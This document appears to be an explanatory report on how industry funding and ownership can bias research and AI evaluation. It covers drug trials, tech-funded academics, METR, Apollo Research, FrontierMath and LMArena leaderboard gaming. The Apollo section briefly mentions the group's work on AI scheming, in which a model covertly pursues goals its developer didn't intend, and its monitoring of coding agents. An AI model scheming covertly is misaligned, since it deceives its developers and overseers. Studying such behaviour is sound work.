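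Joint appointments can tie a whole institute to several companies. The Vector Institute in Toronto gets about a third of its money from industry, and its faculty has included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). Readers can see such a tie if the author lists both employers, but they can't see a doctoral student's hope of a job in industry, which is often realistic. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry.

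Researchers who depend on a company's data may be unable to check it. Academics who joined Social Science One, a programme for sharing Facebook data, waited almost two years to receive any. They had already written several papers when they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, see no sign that Facebook did this on purpose.

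Counts of industry ties depend heavily on where researchers look. Gnewuch and Ruas used funding statements from ten top AI conferences and found that 10 percent of papers published from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company money, and 11 percent did in language research. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at authors' employers instead. Among the 58,687 language technology papers they studied, the share with at least one company author has stayed above a quarter since 2018 and was more than a third in 2024. The samples differ, and company employees may not need outside grants, but someone who read only funding statements would miss most of the papers with company authors.

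Even a thorough search of public records misses most company funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) compared such records with the CVs of academic journal editors. Published funding statements and companies' lists of awards together revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

### What sponsorship does to drug and device trials

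The strongest evidence that sponsorship affects published research comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* notes that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, so researchers can clearly separate sponsored trials from unsponsored ones. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, brought together 75 papers that made this comparison, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). The review reports differences as risk ratios, which here means the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

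| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies found the same. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared results on harms, too few to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed.

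The sponsored studies were run at least as well as the others by the usual standards. Cochrane found no difference in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer checking the studies one at a time would therefore have found little to object to.

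Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. A company pays for a large trial mainly when earlier tests suggest that its drug works, so its trials ought to succeed more often. But this doesn't explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. If they matched in 90 of 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 would mean that they matched in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones.

More recent figures show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes the difference look larger than the equivalent risk ratio of about 1.15. The comparison also leaves out trials with no industry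 funding, and heavily cited trials are probably more successful than most.

### How a sound study can still favour its sponsor

A sponsor can get research that serves its interests without asking anyone to falsify data, for instance by choosing which questions to fund. Coca-Cola has paid for research into how inactivity contributes to obesity. The link is real, but studying it draws attention away from sugar. An AI company could likewise fund honest studies of how people misuse chatbots and none of how its own chatbot responds to vulnerable users.

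The choice of comparison can matter just as much. *Negative pressure wound therapy* discusses a treatment for which one manufacturer sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials. It lists unsuitable comparators among the problems researchers associate with sponsorship, though it found too little data to say whether sponsorship had affected this treatment's record. In an AI benchmark, a lab could produce an unfair ranking from correct scores by running its sponsor's newest model at maximum effort and a rival's model at the default setting.

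Researchers also choose their statistical standards. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) note that Meta, Facebook's owner, used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) in internal research on whether its platform benefits well-being. Meta's joint study with academics on the 2020 American election applied a stricter standard. It found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect this large about 1.5 percent of the time. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the study treated the effect as not significant. The same effect could therefore count as significant under one defensible rule and not under another. This doesn't prove that anyone picked a standard to protect Meta, since such corrections are good practice and different teams did the two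 studies.

A sponsor can also control which studies get published. Suppose its model beats a rival in five of ten fair tests. If the sponsor releases only those five, the published record shows five wins and no losses. Peer reviewers could examine all five papers and find nothing wrong.

Sponsors can change what the public reads by choosing whom to fund, without interfering in anyone's research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that certain heart drugs were safe, and who then rose in their field. Suppose half of all labs use a method that detects a harm in 30 percent of studies, and the other half use one that detects it in 10 percent. If every lab publishes equally often, 20 percent of papers report the harm. If company money lets the labs with the less sensitive method publish three times as many papers as the others,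 the share falls to 15 percent, though no researcher has changed a method or a conclusion.

### Industry ties in technology research

Abdalla and Abdalla checked the CVs and personal websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see who had ever received money from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the table below, "any tie" also includes company funding during graduate study and past work for a company, including internships.

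| Professors and type of tie | Tie | No tie | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29 to 73% |
| AI ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39 to 71% |
| All, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47 to 91% |
| AI ethics, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65 to 98% |

The last column gives the range of possible shares, from none of the unknown cases having a tie to all of them having one. The figures for known cases are probably too high, because one listed award was enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out required a fairly complete CV. The four universities are also among the richest in the field and may attract more company money than others. Even so, at least 65 percent of the professors who had published on AI ethics had some tie. Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the tobacco industry's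 funding of universities, but they don't claim that technology companies intend to distort research, and they accept that most academics are well-intentioned.

More recent counts show that company ties are common but not rising everywhere. At the conferences Gnewuch and Ruas studied, the share of papers with company funding peaked at 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent in 2022. Papers with company funding were more likely to be highly cited. This may be because companies fund the best researchers, or because their money and computing improve the research, and neither would be evidence of bias.

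The most detailed evidence on undeclared ties concerns social media, not AI testing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. About 49 percent of the papers had such a tie, but only 20 percent showed one anywhere in the text and 13 percent declared one as a competing interest. Of the 227 papers whose authors stated that they had no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

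These figures use a broad definition of a tie. If a researcher has written a paper with a Google employee, that counts as a tie in the researcher's later study of Facebook, though many researchers wouldn't consider it a conflict of interest. The researchers who counted the ties argue that the journals' rules cover such cases because findings about one platform can affect them all. A narrower definition would lower the count, but the search also missed consulting, shares, unrestricted gifts and other ties that leave no public record.

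AI research has even weaker norms for disclosing conflicts of interest. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in early 2025, the main association for language research didn't require authors to declare them. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026), a review of research on language technology for education, found 20 papers that acknowledged companies such as Microsoft, but few that discussed conflicts of interest.

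#### From ties to bias

None of these counts shows that a tie changed a result. The closest evidence concerns which topics researchers study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more industry ties than expected in papers about why users share misinformation, and fewer in papers about how platforms shape what happens on them. This pattern would fit a company preference for research that blames users. But companies may have found researchers who already had these interests, or researchers may have needed companies' help for one kind of study and not the other.

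No study of AI benchmarks seems to have done what Cochrane did for drugs, comparing how sponsors' products fare in sponsored and unsponsored tests. Poor disclosure would make such a study hard to do. Suppose half of all benchmark papers have a tie to a sponsor, and 64 percent of these favour the sponsor's model, against 50 percent of the rest. If only two in five tied papers declare the tie, the other three will be counted as independent. About 55 percent of the apparently independent papers will then favour the sponsor's model, making the real gap of 14 points look like about 9.

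### One audit of a funder and one study with Meta

Academics sometimes publish findings that are awkward for a company that supports them. The 2026 social media study has two authors from a University of Washington centre that has received money and cloud computing credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies investigated. They disclosed this support. The findings were only mildly embarrassing for Microsoft, since the study linked more than twice as many authors to Meta as to Microsoft, and most of the criticism fell on academics and journals.

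At a 2024 workshop, an OpenAI manager mentioned the company's collaboration with a Stanford centre on Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a widely used benchmark, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Ties like this are easier to find than evidence of their effects. A university benchmark that ranked its own sponsor's model last would be a better test of independence.

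Critics say Meta's joint research with academics on the 2020 election was too favorable to the company because of ties between them. The two lead academics had ties to Meta before the project. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's appointed outside observer called this arrangement "independence by permission".

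During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced how much harmful content users saw. The researchers' papers didn't mention this when they came out, so reviewers couldn't allow for it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) compare it to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Meta may well have introduced the measures because of the election rather than the study. Either way, the results describe a platform with less harmful content than usual, and the academics depended on Meta to tell them about the measures.

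### Peer review, tenure and open data

Peer review gives university research a safeguard that newspapers and private evaluators lack. Other experts read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and they can catch a weak comparison or an overstated conclusion. But they see only what the authors submit, so they can't see dropped tests or a company's secret changes to its product.

Journal editors and reviewers may also have industry ties. In the social media study, editors with recent industry ties handled 35 percent of the papers for which the researchers could identify an academic editor. About 30 percent of the reviewers who had agreed to be named also had such ties. The published papers disclosed none of these ties, though reviewers may have told the journals privately. The researchers also found industry-tied editors handling papers by their own recent co-authors, but found no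 independent editors doing so.

Tenure protects a professor's job and salary, but not the lab's computing credits or its access to unreleased models. It doesn't protect doctoral students, who often run the experiments and may soon be looking for jobs in industry. A tenured professor who needs only a public chatbot and a small budget is therefore in a stronger position to criticise its maker than one whose research requires a large computing donation.

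AI researchers have a better record on sharing data and code. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that provided both code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. Papers with industry authors were documented no worse than purely academic ones. The conferences' reproducibility checklists had no clear effect, since most of the improvement had begun before the conferences introduced them.

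Coakley and colleagues estimate that independent researchers could reproduce 64 percent of the 2024 papers. An earlier study had reproduced 86 percent of papers with open code and data, and 33 percent of those with open data alone. In 2024 these groups made up 64 and 27 percent of papers, so the estimate is

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64.

The 86 percent comes from only seven papers, six of which the earlier study reproduced, so the true figure could be much lower. The calculation also doesn't account for whether the models the papers tested still exist.

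### Repeating a test after the model has gone

Another team could expose a biased benchmark by repeating the study, even if reviewers and readers had missed the bias. But once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer use it. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. Almost 78 percent were of closed commercial models. In 42 percent of cases, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to do so within two years.

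Publishing a paper takes up much of the time before a model is retired. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and a third of the papers that mention it appeared afterwards. OpenAI plans to retire the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and at least 170 biomedical papers have already used it. Most of these papers apply models to medical tasks and don't rank them for buyers, but a team that wanted to repeat a ranking would face the same deadline.

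A developer can also change a closed model without changing its name, as *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) notes. If a university reports a score of 80 and a second team gets 72 a year later, nobody can tell without the old version whether the first team favoured its sponsor or the developer altered the model.

Open models are safer for labs to depend on because anyone can keep a copy, but many researchers use them through a hosting service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through such a service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. The largest had 675 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, so few university labs could have run it on their own machines.

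Sarkar's results also show why a failed replication is weak evidence of bias. The study ranked models by how consistently they answered when given the same prompt more than once. When Sarkar recalculated the ranking on random resamples of the prompts, the worst model stayed last 99 percent of the time, but the best stayed first only 68 percent of the time. A tester could favour a sponsor's model enough to move it from second to first, and the change would look like ordinary noise.

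Conferences accept work that may not be reproducible because refusing all work on closed models would exclude many of the most important systems. *FIKA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark paper, answers "No" to a checklist question on whether its experiments are reproducible, since it tests closed models and agents that browse the web. Guidance from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, allows limited access to closed models as long as other researchers have "some path" to verifying the results, but verification may become impossible soon after the conference. Researchers could justify taking that risk, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds that they often don't explain why they chose an open or closed model.

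*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* suggests including an open model in every study of a closed one. Another team could then rerun the open model to check that the test works as described, though this wouldn't verify the closed model's score. Sarkar recommends publishing every raw answer with the date of the test. Outsiders could then regrade the answers after the model is retired and catch generous scoring. They still couldn't ask the model questions that the original lab had avoided, or find out about runs that the lab never saved.

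## Who pays and who owns the organizations that evaluate AI models

Most of the test results in the system card released with a model come from the developer's own staff. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68 percent were internal. About 166 came from outside organizations, or roughly two per card.

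The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some had taken money from a developer whose models they helped to test. Brundage and colleagues also describe a small field, giving as examples four private specialists (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government agencies, one American and one British.

Much of these evaluators' funding came from a few charities, companies and governments. Some concentration would occur by chance. If each of 20 grants came from one of ten funders picked at random, the funders would average two grants each, but the busiest would probably make four or five. The study found that the actual funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

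The map relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may fund a larger share of outside testing than it shows. A count of evaluations also gives a quick run of a public benchmark the same weight as an investigation that took weeks. Developers decide what goes into a system card, so they could leave a finding out. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that they can also promote an evaluator's findings by featuring them there.

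Outside testers may be more active than system cards suggest, at least on subjects they can study without a developer's help. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on bias, privacy, environmental costs and similar topics. It found the developers' reporting thinner than the outside work, often superficial and in some areas declining.

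### Why good tests are hard to pay for

A benchmark helps everyone who reads its scores, but its maker can charge only some of them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a simple model. A private maker improves its benchmark until

α × (extra value to the public) = extra cost,

where α is the fraction of that value the maker can collect. Suppose harder problems would cost $1 million and be worth $3 million to the public. If α is 0.2, the maker gets back $600,000 and doesn't write them.

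The cost also rises as AI models improve, because problems that every model solves can't show which model is better, and few people can write problems hard enough to distinguish them. The paper uses a theoretical economic model, and some of its evidence on what such experts earn comes from micro1, a company that supplies them. But the paper's basic argument about public goods is standard, and it explains why evaluators look for sponsors.

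Charities have filled part of the funding gap. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. Developers are the obvious sponsors because they have the most money and the most use for a hard test, but they are also the companies being tested.

### METR: donations and free tokens

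METR's funding comes mainly from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute. A contract to advise the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free tokens from them.

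METR also refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, a rule that its *Why donate?* repeats. In an earlier fundraising appeal, though, METR was open to gifts from such employees as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was high, because an evaluator that got 40 percent of its budget from these employees, many of whom own shares in their companies, would have had good reason to worry about offending them.

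The stricter rule makes fundraising harder, because people who work at AI companies are natural donors: they are often both rich and worried about AI. METR also said in the appeal that fundraising limited its hiring, and that it has to compete with the same companies for researchers, whose pay had risen sharply.

Developers could still withdraw METR's tokens and early access. The tokens would be easier to replace, because Kapoor and colleagues' large comparison of agents cost only about $40,000, and although METR's tests are longer, its donors could probably cover a larger bill. But no donor can buy access to a model that a developer hasn't released. Refusing company money therefore removes the part of METR's dependence that was easiest to remove, and its agreements on access and publication have to deal with the rest.

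No published evidence shows that a funder or a supplier of tokens has changed a METR finding, but no one has run a study that could detect such a change.

### Apollo Research: paid by the companies it tests

Apollo Research specializes in scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, under the legal umbrella of the charity Rethink Priorities. At launch, it asked donors for $1.4 million to cover its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700.

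Apollo Research now charges developers for its work. According to Apollo's *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they do in older industries. Apollo takes no payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a developer don't work on that developer's evaluation.

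Charging developers for evaluations has some merit, because an evaluator that works for free has to please donors instead and can only do as much testing as they will fund. The rule against accepting grants and investments from developers is also useful. A contract pays for a defined piece of work, whereas an open-ended grant is hard to distinguish from a gift, and an investment would make the developer a part owner of the evaluator.

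But the published rules don't limit how much of Apollo's revenue may come from one developer. Only a few companies build leading models. If five of them bought equal amounts of testing, losing one would cost Apollo a fifth of that income, a much larger threat than the *Wall Street Journal* faced from any mutual fund that advertised in it.

In January 2026 Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a company that has owners but also a stated social purpose. It said it could not meet the demand for its work as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y, none of them an AI developer, and bought its intellectual property from the old nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. Donors still pay for some of its research and policy work.

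The new company also sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo wants its first customers to be companies at the forefront of building or using agents, so a developer may end up buying both evaluations and monitoring. Apollo would then have more to lose from a harsh report. But reports that agents misbehave also help sell monitoring, so Apollo gains if customers are alarmed. It's hard to guess which incentive is stronger.

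As a safeguard, Apollo reserves the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. With one seat of three or two of six, these directors could raise concerns but not outvote the others.

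Apollo's record shows that paid evaluators can still publish unwelcome findings. In the year it worked with OpenAI on o1, it published what it describes as the first evidence that leading models can scheme. No one can say whether an unpaid tester would have found more. METR and Apollo sometimes study the same models, so comparing how severely they judge the same behaviour would be informative, but they would first have to agree on what to measure.

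### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and runs benchmarks. The funding of FrontierMath, its best-known benchmark, is the best-documented case of a developer paying for a test of its own models.

#### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes how the benchmark was funded and who controls it. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems. OpenAI owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

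Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. This restriction explains why the public didn't know, but not why many of the mathematicians didn't, because the contract let Epoch tell them that an AI company was paying.

More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to the benchmark and signed agreements to keep the problems secret. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, or asked for more money.

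o3 scored 25.2 percent, when no earlier model had managed more than 2 percent. OpenAI had run the test itself. Epoch updated its paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support, but the footnote didn't mention who owned the problems or could see the answers. Epoch explained that only in January 2025, after a public complaint. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then said that he believed the score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until the held-back problems were ready. So the one safeguard that would have allowed an independent check didn't yet exist when OpenAI advertised the result.

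A company that has the answers can train a model on them, which OpenAI had promised not to do, though only verbally. It can also use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model during development, which a promise not to train on the problems doesn't cover. The chosen version will then do better on this benchmark than on other mathematics of the same difficulty.

The public release of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than OpenAI's original figure. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 with different settings and on a smaller set of problems, so the difference doesn't show that access to the answers raised the original score.

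#### Did access raise the scores?

Later results offer a better test, because Epoch reports separately on the problems whose solutions OpenAI can't see. Tier 4 is the hardest group. These are the scores of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| | Solutions OpenAI can see | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
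| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

On Tiers 1–3, the model scored 10 points higher on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions than on the others. On Tier 4, it scored 30 points lower on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of those eight had been held back from OpenAI, compared with the three or so expected if access made no difference.

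There is no sign here of a large advantage, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the results are consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. OpenAI also had the questions, though not the solutions, for the 53 held-back problems in those tiers, so both groups could have benefited from its access. The 20 held-back problems in Tier 4 are a cleaner test because OpenAI had neither the questions nor the solutions.

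In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the episode the collapse of FrontierMath. That seems too strong given the later scores. The episode damaged the mathematicians' trust and hurt anyone who relied on the o3 figure in the month after it came out.

#### What changed

Epoch AI now discloses on the benchmark's page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has promised to tell future contributors about sponsors before they start work. It also runs a newer collection of unsolved problems and sells access to the programs that check solutions. On its *FrontierMath* page for this collection, Epoch promises to grant access on uniform terms and to give no one exclusive access. OpenAI has paid for work on these programs, but its rivals can buy access too.

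Holding back solutions is a sensible remedy, but it may not make every benchmark more useful. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, keeping test items private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few.

In June 2026 Epoch AI updated FrontierMath to address errors in 42 percent of the problems, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records. Scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. These errors had probably distorted the scores more than any favour to OpenAI had.

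Epoch lists an audit of FrontierMath's data among its 2026 projects with OpenAI. A developer with access to the solutions can more easily find mistakes in them, but it has more reason to report an error that lowered its own model's score than one that lowered a rival's. The stable rankings suggest that such selective reporting did not happen on a large scale.

#### Epoch's income now

Epoch AI's *Funders* is unusually detailed. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts, totaling about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of that, or 96 percent, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Since 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also paid Epoch for specific projects, including evaluations of models from Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch doesn't publish the amounts they paid.

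Epoch also invests some of its funds in chip and AI companies, as part of a wider portfolio. The investments are meant to pay off in the futures where its work matters most. They give Epoch a small financial interest in good news about AI in general, but little reason to favor one developer.

On these figures, losing a single charity's funding would hurt Epoch far more than losing OpenAI's. This is an example of the concentration that the system-card study found. Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) also backed Apollo and is the Tarbell Center's largest donor. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported both METR and Epoch.

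An evaluator that turns down a developer's money can still depend on donors who have profited from that developer. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt as participants. Tallinn has given Epoch $600,000, Moskovitz's fortune funds Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt's funds Schmidt Sciences. Nothing suggests that any of them has tried to protect Anthropic, and a donor giving away tens of millions of dollars may not care much about the value of one investment.

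Government funders can also have financial ties to AI companies. The AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's models and has given money to METR, and OpenAI has made a grant to an alignment research fund that the institute runs. The grant is for research, not evaluations, and a government can replace the money more easily than a small nonprofit could.

### LMArena

LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, runs the leaderboard on which Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of such votes into a score for each model. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

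1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes.

#### From research project to company

Researchers at Berkeley created the LMArena leaderboard in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, at first with grants and donations. Investors, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, later bought stakes in it. Midha (2025), writing for the firm in *Investing in LMArena*, argued that no business will bet on AI systems that only their creators have evaluated. The firm has also invested in xAI and Mistral, whose models the leaderboard ranks.

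LMArena began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses in September 2025. A few months later it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly triple its valuation in May 2025. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. The research firm Sacra estimates that LMArena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026 and that a few large customers supplied much of its early revenue. Customers pay for what they use, so an offended customer could cut its spending without cancelling a contract.

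Besides getting scores, developers can use LMArena to test a model on real users before its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 under the codename "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). LMArena therefore plays a part in developing the products it evaluates.

#### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the strongest criticism of LMArena, appeared before LMArena had a paid product. It examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that LMArena let a few large developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

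Publishing the best of several tries raises a score even if the versions are identical, just as it does when a tester reruns a benchmark for a sponsor. Suppose a developer enters five equally good versions, each with a true score of 1300. Because votes are noisy, the site measures 1288, 1294, 1300, 1306 and 1312. The developer publishes the version that scored 1312 and withdraws the rest. It now ranks above a rival's only entry, which has a true score of 1305 and was measured at exactly 1305. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five scores is about 12 points too high on average, and the best of 27 is about 20 points too high.

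Real versions of a model differ, which makes the gain from choosing among them larger but harder to judge. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that choosing among ten versions could add about 100 points. Ordinary noise can't produce a gain that large, so most of it would have to come from versions that voters truly preferred. A developer does nothing wrong by finding a better version and selling it. Testing many versions becomes a problem when the developer publishes one version's score and sells another, as Meta did, or when its smaller rivals don't know that they could have tried ten versions too.

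The big developers also received more data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all votes and questions, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared about 30 percent. This matters because developers can train on the questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

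These critics have a conflict of interest too. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began their inquiry after noticing that the site was showing Cohere's model to few voters. They disclose this in the paper. The other five worked at universities or a nonprofit institute, and much of the evidence comes from public records that others can check. A repost of a news story, *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, notes that LMArena has vehemently denied helping developers game its rankings. LMArena disputes the effect and intention of private testing more than its existence, and such testing is now openly part of its business.

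Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three versions per developer at a time. They accepted that developers have legitimate reasons to test an unreleased model anonymously. Permanent publication would remove most of the advantage, since readers could see all five scores in the example above, not just the 1312.

The developers' fees are unlikely to explain these advantages, because LMArena gave them to large developers while it was funded by grants and donations. At the time, it needed those developers' newest models, without which few people would have visited the site. Singh and colleagues suspect that the problems grew gradually, through concessions to the larger companies. If so, the need for access to models was enough to make LMArena favor those companies, which is what people usually fear payment will do. The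 same companies have since begun paying LMArena fees, which gives them a second source of influence over the site.

#### How many tries can a lead survive?

Outsiders don't know how many versions a developer tried, so they can't simply correct its score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden tries it would take for a published lead to stop being good evidence.

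How much caution is needed depends on how alike the versions are. Entering many versions that get the same questions right and wrong gives a developer only one real chance, while each version that fails on different questions adds another. Under a range of plausible assumptions, Yang and Chen found that 27 related versions require as much caution as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different ranking that scores models on fixed sets of questions. In 391 of 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another, the higher model's lead lacked statistical support, even before they adjusted for versions a developer might have tried without disclosing them. Of the few leads with statistical support, one lost it if the developer had tried as few as three versions, while another, from a later edition of the leaderboard, survived every adjustment they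 tried. Even if the tester were completely independent, the scores usually couldn't show whether a sponsor's model deserves first place over second.

### Testers that developers own, and one that they don't

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Scale mostly sells training data that people have written or labelled, but it also publishes leaderboards that rank Meta's models against others. If a biased ranking lowered Scale's value, Meta would bear only about half of the loss, but it would keep all of the gain from selling more of its own AI. A biased ranking would therefore cost Meta less than it would cost an owner whose only business was Scale.

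Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with Scale after its deal with Meta. They were probably more worried that Meta would learn what data they were buying than that rankings would be unfair. Their reaction shows that customers can quickly punish a loss of independence when their own secrets are at risk. People who only read a leaderboard can't do the same, because they have no contract to cancel.

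A researcher could test for favouritism with the difference-in-differences method from the newspaper studies, by comparing how Meta's models rank on Scale's leaderboards with how they rank on others, before and after June 2025. No such study seems to exist.

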